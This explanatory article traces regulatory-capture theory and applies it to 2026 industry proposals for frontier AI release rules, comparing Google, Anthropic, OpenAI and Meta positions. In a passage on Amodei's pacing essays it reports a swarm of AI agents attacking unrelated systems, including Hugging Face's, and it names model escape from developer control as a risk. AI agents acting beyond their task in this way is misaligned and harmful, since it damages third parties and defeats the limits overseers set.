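# Regulatory capture and frontier AI: industry-written release rules and the incentive to favour gated release

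## What is regulatory capture, and what is a gated release?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence causes a rule or regulator to serve that industry at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists developed the idea from cases such as railways, airlines and broadcasting. It is now a common accusation in debates over artificial intelligence, where critics aim it mostly at the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

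In a gated release, the developer offers a model only through a service it controls, or only to approved users, and does not publish the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, run and alter.

### Regulation "acquired by the industry"

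In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce, which no firm can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. He expected every industry with enough political strength to seek control of entry. Entry barriers keep the gain among existing firms, whereas a subsidy attracts new firms that share it.

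Stigler's main worked example was trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He compared the limits across states and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where more of the roads were well surfaced. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the train, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000. But heavy trucks also damage weak roads, which is a public concern, so even this example mixes private and public motives.

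Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Later writers applied it to his theory and broadened its meaning. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes two definitions from *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's 2006 review of the theory and evidence. The broad one defines capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and the narrow one as the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad definition covers almost all successful lobbying, including lobbying by charities.

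### What counts as evidence of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter test. For them capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it has to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong;
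- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Stigler required much less evidence. He held that one can deduce a law's purpose from its effects by finding out who gained. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, saw a flaw in this method. Every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some.

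Showing that an industry wanted a regulation is little better proof of capture than showing that it benefited. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision and, as it aged, would lean toward "the business and railroad view of things". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss object that it records one interested observer's expectations and is not evidence of what the commission later did.

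Some well-known cases of regulatory capture look weaker on closer inspection. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later scholars attributed this to the quiet influence of stations that wanted no new competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination of the historical record found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. The case for capture is stronger for the airlines. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Moss and Carpenter think this comes closest of any American example to passing their test for capture, but they still regard the link between the airlines' efforts and the board's policy as unproven.

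A firm that lobbies for a rule and gets it has not necessarily captured the regulator. The rule may also serve the public, or the government may have adopted it for its own reasons. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which applied the concept to AI, likewise excludes successful lobbying for policies that benefit the public. A rule that gives big companies an advantage does not prove capture either. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the later views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who points to American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Such rules may do good on balance but still carry heavy fixed costs, which large firms bear more easily. Many smaller banks closed or left the market after Dodd-Frank.

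Carpenter and Moss concede that the strict test may miss real cases because intent is hard to document. The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means a drift from statutory intent toward what the industry wants. This is workable for an agency that applies an old law, but much less useful when the industry helped draft the statute or when the debate is about a law that nobody has written yet.

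Definitions of capture also differ on whether a company's sincerity matters. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the industry must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, so a company that honestly but mistakenly believes its preferred rule protects everyone would not qualify. Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence result in a harmful outcome. The think tank R Street, in an essay on AI safety rules, uses a still looser definition, in which capture is industry steering regulation to its own advantage and harm to consumers is a consequence. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about an AI company's lobbying and still disagree about whether to call it capture.

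Capture also varies in degree, which Moss and Carpenter express in a formula. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. A rule is worth having if B − K reaches some minimum, η. Capture is weak if B − K − C still reaches that minimum. It is strong when C exceeds B − K − η, in which case the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Suppose a testing requirement prevents harm worth 100 and costs 60, and η is zero. If industry influence causes a loss of 30, the public is still 10 better off, and the sensible remedy is to repair the rule. If the loss is 50, repeal or replacement makes more sense. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

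### Exclusionary rules and weak rules

Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. In one of their examples, two US federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised.

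Moss and Carpenter believe the corrosive kind is probably more common now. Firms in an industry can easily agree that they want fewer obligations, but they find it harder to unite behind a barrier that helps some of them and hurts the rest. Wei and colleagues note that most people who discuss capture in AI mean the exclusionary kind, although the policy experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none.

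Deregulation may cure exclusionary capture, but it is what firms seek through corrosive capture. A single rule can also involve both. For example, a standard might require paperwork that a small newcomer cannot afford, while requiring no change from the companies that wrote it.

### Money, expertise and a shared outlook

The most familiar way to influence officials is with money, through campaign contributions or the prospect of a well-paid industry job for those who have been helpful (the "revolving door"). Dal Bó's review also covers influence through threats and through information supplied by lobbyists.

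Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, argues that officials often lack technical training, and that even trained staff do not know how firms deploy their systems. They therefore ask the firms, which have reason to recommend rules that match their existing practice. Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and relied in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The industry tried to shape the bill more than to stop it, and large platforms could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms could. Yet Dickinson grants that nobody need have acted in bad faith and that the law did expand users' rights. By Moss and Carpenter's measure, that would be weak capture at most. They also cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty,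 who argues that relying on an industry's expertise, even with the resulting bias toward the industry, can still serve the public better than a ban or no regulation.

The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators absorb an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they believe they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) builds a cultural account of capture from an ethnographic study of digital trade provisions in international agreements. Wei and colleagues add that industry can also influence policymakers indirectly, through academics, think tanks and the media. All this is hard to prove, but Carpenter and Moss still count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own gain.

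### Release options from internal use to open weights

A developer with a finished model can choose how much access to give others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The table regroups these levels by the powers the developer keeps.

| Release option | Monitor use | Refuse users | Withdraw the model | Charge |
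|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes, all outsiders | Yes | Only for products built with it |
| Service for approved partners | Yes | Yes, one by one | Yes | Yes, by contract |
| Public service, free or paid | Yes | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes | Yes, by subscription or amount of use |
| Download for approved users | Barely | Only before the download | Not reliably | Yes, but copies may escape |
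| Open weights | No | No | No | For its own hosting, against rival hosts |

Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began at the closed end of the scale, where outsiders knew the models existed but could not use them. In the most extreme case, the developer keeps even the model's existence secret. A developer may also release a model in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms in the meantime.

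In the hosted options, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer can track accounts, limit the rate of requests and cut off customers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer can update safety filters or shut the whole system down. This control is imperfect because approved users may share their passwords or screens, and Solaiman notes that attackers can exploit a system even when they can only query it. Solaiman uses "gated" only for the selection of users, which is narrower than the debate over release rules requires. A chatbot open to every paying customer is ungated in that sense, but it is a gated release in the wider sense because its developer keeps the weights and can still turn anyone away.

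Developers can also compromise between a hosted service and an open download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that for frontier models above a set danger threshold, developers could grant downloads only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. But the downloaded files would be easy to copy. Stability AI at first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

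Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them once they are public. Users can strip out the safeguards, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models, against their licence terms, as a sign that such terms give little protection. The largest models need costly hardware, however, which for now confines the most serious misuse to well-resourced groups.

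Openness also has benefits. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny, safety research that needs access to the weights, the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines, and more competition in a market that a few rich firms dominate. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so has an interest in openness, helped write their framework, though they are frank about the dangers.

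At most levels of this scale, the developer decides who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies decide instead, which raises the question of who controls those bodies.

That question became pressing in 2026, when companies that gate their strongest models began to propose release rules for frontier models in general. In June Google proposed an industry-funded, federally supervised body, the Frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), and in September reports emerged that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A company with a gated service can comply with a rule that requires developers to monitor users or be able to withdraw a model, but a company that publishes its weights cannot. Such a rule may be sound safety policy, a way to raise rivals' costs, or both.

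## What release rules have the leading AI companies proposed?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all proposed rules for frontier models during 2026, while Meta argued against reviewing models before release. The three companies that want rules disagree mainly about who should have the final say. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the institutions their leaders had taken as models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

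In 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier safety and common standards. Microsoft also published a plan that year for a new regulator to license the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares this plan with the more recent positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

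### Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator

Google published its proposal for FARO on 25 June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that also covers jobs, child safety, copyright and energy. The paper presents FARO as a middle way between heavy regulation and none. It cites precedents including FINRA, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, state bar associations and the New York Stock Exchange. According to Google, these are private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their members, subject to a government agency's veto.

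FARO's board would include independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions that Google does not specify. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Google argues that FARO could pay market salaries to attract people who understand the technology, and that its staff could hold security clearances. FARO would keep a collection of standards and benchmarks for building, testing and deploying frontier models, drawing on federal experts, industry practice and the guidelines of groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Google also hopes that other governments would accept FARO's verification of a model instead of checking the model again themselves.

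Any company that develops a frontier model would become a member, so the definition of "frontier" would determine who has to comply. Google suggests starting with models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, to train, which is a rough measure of the computing used. Google regards this threshold as a placeholder because it can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It wants FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology to replace the threshold promptly with a test of whether a model meaningfully helps with cyberattacks or gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

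At first, FARO would mostly check whether companies follow their own rules. Each developer would publish a safety framework that sets out risk thresholds, the precautions for each threshold, measures against theft of unreleased weights, and plans for responding to incidents. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed this framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as certification by the developer rather than a discretionary government power to block a release.

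An outside audit firm would check once a year whether the company had kept to its framework. Google calls this a "procedural" audit because the auditor would not judge whether the framework was good enough or whether the model was safe. The company would have three protections. Auditors would work from a standard, predefined set of documents, such as model cards (the summaries that developers publish about a model). The company could respond to the findings and submit a plan to correct any problems before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to FARO in confidence, which Google says is necessary to protect trade secrets and sensitive security findings.

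FARO could later require "substantive" audits of the models themselves, once it had validated technical standards. Meanwhile, developers would give the US government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national-security areas, as a June executive order outlined. FARO would supplement that arrangement.

Google's documents leave it unclear how much of this would be compulsory. The comparison with FINRA implies binding rules, but the white paper mostly describes what FARO "could" do, and Google's president of global affairs wrote of "voluntary audits" when announcing it (Walker, 2026).

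### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

Hassabis published his own proposal on 14 July. It was also based on FINRA, but his standards body would examine the AI models themselves from the start. Laboratories would share a new model with it up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The reviews could later become a condition of market access. If they uncovered major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding, because testing on this scale needs well-paid specialists and a lot of computing power. He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

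Other technology executives soon supported the idea, including Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, Aaron Levie of the software company Box, and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and head of AI Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis (Fortune, 2026). Three days after the essay was published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

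That plan stalled as a draft executive order. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) cites a report by the technology publication The Information that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese-language summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the setback to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

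On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named SAFA. The three companies planned to launch it without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

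SAFA would have four main jobs:

- to support testing by third parties before a model's deployment;
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- to spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- to accredit outside auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, but they had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

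Membership was also undecided. SAFA would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the first round of members would probably exclude Meta and many developers of open-weight models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that these developers would struggle to take part in writing the standards. Stan noted in late September that nobody had yet set out what powers SAFA would have over a company that broke its rules.

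The working group drew its candidates for senior posts from both American parties and from outside the three companies. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

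### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic proposed a larger role for government. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the company had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He said the risks had now arrived and called for "more serious and binding regulation". He compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed.

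Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, would apply the obligations to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of Google's, but the financial test would exempt a small company even if it trained a very large model. Anthropic expects that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

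The framework concentrates on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Covered developers would test for all four and publish a safety framework. When they released a materially more capable model for general access, they would also publish a system card describing its abilities and test results. Every six months they would report on the risks of their models, including any substantially riskier ones used only internally. The public version of this report should let readers reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. Developers would report serious safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

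Under Anthropic's proposal, at least one independent evaluator would regularly check these assessments. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the developer and use its most capable models. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. It would have to keep trade secrets and security matters confidential, but the developer generally could not stop it from publishing criticism. Under Google's proposal, auditors would report confidentially and only to FARO.

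Anthropic acknowledges that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. To keep evaluators financially independent, the government could fund them, or developers could pay into a common pool. A public agency might eventually take over the evaluations.

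The framework is less definite on the power to block a release. Axios reported in July that Amodei wanted an agency with this power from its first day. Anthropic's document says that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it offers a set of options and allows for a lighter start. In the main option, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
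- the evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

Only the last ground depends on how dangerous the model is. The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the developer cannot do once the weights are public.

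Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. Legislators could require it to seek remedies in court instead of imposing them itself, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast judicial review. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might impose a temporary measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

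Anthropic opposes federal preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws) unless Congress passes rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic says the federal law should override state rules only on the functions it covers, such as catastrophic-risk testing.

### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this and said the bill put its June framework's proposals into legislative form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under this draft, the government could stop a release, or halt a model already in use, only in the face of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from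 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Politico noted that the wording of Anthropic's draft mirrors California's AI laws, including the transparency law SB 53. California uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to set when the government may intervene.

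Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine laboratories and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The reported draft is narrower than the framework in some respects. The framework's options include a ban on new deployments if a company skips an evaluation or uses an unqualified evaluator, or if the evaluation finds a significant risk. They refer to imminent risk only for emergency measures and fast-tracked lawsuits. Politico's list of dangers that would be grounds for blocking a model omits automated AI research, the framework's fourth risk. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

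Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some AI safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Within days of the leak, Anthropic announced it would revise part of the draft.

### Amodei's essays on the pace of development

Most of these proposals deal with a finished model. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should also slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its own successors, and he feared that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including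 those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but Amodei believed a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

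On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, so its authority would begin well before release. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

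The essay also takes a firmer line on state law than the October draft. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also writes that compliance with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Two months earlier, Anthropic had been one of the three companies planning SAFA.

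Amodei announced several voluntary steps by Anthropic at the same time. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Public Policy Agenda* relies more on existing institutions. Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's central testing body, but that the agenda does not address whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. In a separate essay, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane described a "reverse federalism" in which state laws would be a bridge to a national standard. OpenAI wants every state to require a public safety framework, independent audits and incident reports.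 The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while the states would lead on matters such as child safety, energy and education.

Meta, which does not control access to its open-weight models, rejects review before release. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that the United States could lose its lead in AI if a release were delayed "even by a month". He proposed that companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training, so that officials could study a model without delaying its launch. Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in Meta's position.

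### The White House accord and the proposals compared

AI companies also made voluntary commitments directly to the government. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

Deadlines followed on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Meta has therefore accepted an outside auditor but still opposes a review that could delay a release.

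The table compares the main proposals. SAFA's entries describe the plan as of late September, and the entries for Anthropic's bill describe the draft before the promised revision.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who audits | Who can block a release | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Developers at first, later FARO under a federal veto | Industry | Professional audit firms | No explicit power; the developer attests before release | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, until a capability test replaces the figure |
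| SAFA | SAFA | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's original plan | Outside auditors accredited by SAFA | Undecided | Undecided; probably not Meta or many open-weight developers at first |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers write their own frameworks; the law and an agency set the requirements | Government or a common industry fund, among other options | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | An agency, directly or through a court | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
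| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets the threshold for blocking | Laboratories may pay evaluators | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge, if the risk is imminent | Frontier developers |
| OpenAI's agenda | States for now, with a national standard later | Not specified | Independent auditors, with testing by CAISI | Not addressed | Frontier developers |
| Meta's position | No standard for release | Not specified | No external audit | Nobody | Companies training frontier models would share them with the government |
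| White House accord | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Companies hire their own auditors | Outside auditors | No binding power; the commitments are voluntary | Six named companies have accepted the December deadline |

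## How can a safety rule profit the companies that ask for it?

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more and so lets it raise prices or win their customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is one reason a company might ask for regulation that seems to go against its own interest, though it may also ask because it believes the public needs the rule.

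### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitor gives up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not have to lose money first. Rivals with higher costs cut their output straight away, so the firm can charge more or sell more even if nobody leaves the market. A mandatory product standard, one of the paper's examples, may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

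Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm sells to the customers the fringe does not supply. When a rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less at any given price and leaves more customers to the dominant firm. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price at which it can sell its present output rises by more than its average cost does.

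How far the price goes up depends on how buyers and competitors react. Let *m* be the amount the rule adds to the fringe's cost of producing one more unit. Let *s* be the number of extra units the fringe supplies when the price rises by a dollar, and *d* the number of units by which customers cut their purchases. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

Δp = m × s / (s + d).

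Suppose the rule adds $6 to the fringe's cost per unit, *s* is 20 and *d* is 10. The price rises by $4, so the dominant firm profits as long as the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If customers can easily switch to something the rule does not cover, *d* is much larger, and if it is 100, the price rises by only $1. A rule on American models would therefore be less profitable for its sponsor if customers could easily use foreign ones.

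Customers usually lose from such a rule because they pay more. But Salop and Scheffman allow that customers can be better off, even at a higher price, if the measure also makes them value the product more. A testing rule that made AI models more trustworthy might have this effect, so a rule can profit its sponsor and still benefit the public.

### A worked example with a fixed cost

The formula applies to costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak (2015) point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that compliance costs are mostly fixed. A safety framework, for example, costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. A fixed cost gives a company no reason to change its price, but it can drive the company out of the market or keep it from entering.

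Two hypothetical companies, Large and Small, have annual revenues of $10 billion and $100 million. Small makes an operating profit of $15 million a year. A new rule costs each company $20 million a year, which is 0.2% of Large's revenue and 20% of Small's. Small now loses $5 million a year and closes.

The difference in percentages does not by itself make Large any richer. Large gains only if it picks up enough of Small's business to cover its own compliance bill:

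a × μ × R > C,

where *a* is the share of Small's sales that moves to Large, *μ* is the profit Large makes on each extra dollar of sales, *R* is Small's revenue and *C* is what the rule costs Large. If 60% of Small's sales move and Large keeps half of each extra dollar, Large earns an extra $30 million and pays $20 million. It gains more if it can also raise its prices once Small has gone. The table varies the assumptions and leaves any price increase out.

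| Assumptions | What happens to Small | Change in Large's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pay; 60% of Small's sales move to Large | Closes | +$10 million |
| Both pay; 30% of the sales move | Closes | −$5 million |
| Both pay; investors cover Small's losses | Stays open | −$20 million |
| Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt | Stays open and pays nothing | −$20 million |
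| Both must comply, but Large already does most of the work and pays only $2 million more; 60% of the sales move | Closes | +$28 million |

An exemption for small companies thus removes the gain and leaves Large with the cost of complying. But if Large had already adopted the practice voluntarily, complying would cost it little under any version of the rule.

The exemption can still hold back a growing challenger. Suppose Small reaches revenue of $490 million and also keeps half of each extra dollar. Another $20 million in sales would bring in $10 million of profit but take Small over the threshold, where it would owe $20 million a year. It would do better to stay below the threshold until it could add more than $40 million in sales at once.

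This can work even if Large is no bigger than its rivals. Hviid and Olczak show that a company can gain from a rule that raises everyone's fixed costs equally, or even raises its own the most. Suppose three identical companies each earn 9 before fixed costs of 6, for a profit of 3. If there were only two companies, each would earn 16 before fixed costs. A rule that raises fixed costs to 9 would leave all three with no profit, so one leaves. The other two then each make a profit of 16 − 9 = 7, more than double what they made before.

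This result holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms, because each additional competitor reduces the others' profits by less than the one before. It also depends on the company that sponsors the rule surviving. Under some conditions, a less efficient company can use such a rule to drive out a more efficient one. Hviid and Olczak conclude that governments should be wary when firms seem to argue against their own narrow interests, since they may expect to face fewer competitors.

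### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants such a rule is more likely to get it if other people want it for better reasons. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) bases this argument on his time in government. He joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. The representatives were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

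Yandle named his theory after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted them because they shut down the legal competition. Regulators also liked the laws because they were easy to administer. In Yandle's view, industries do best when a "solution" to a real public concern also moves money to them.

R Street applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the big developers as the bootleggers. The advocates' moral case makes the public less likely to see the companies' support for regulation as self-interested. R Street does not accuse the advocates of bad faith, and accepts that people in the industry may share their fears. It argues that the costs of regulation fall mostly on smaller firms and newcomers, whatever anyone's motives.

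The theory explains how a rule can win support, but it is little help in judging whether the rule is good. Bootleggers may profit from a Sunday closing law whether or not it reduces drunkenness. Opponents of AI rules also have mixed coalitions. A company that publishes its weights saves money if there is no release rule, and it has sincere allies among researchers who value open models. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by another economist with government experience, found such alliances everywhere, but the moral arguments that won differed between administrations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

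### Control over the definition of "frontier"

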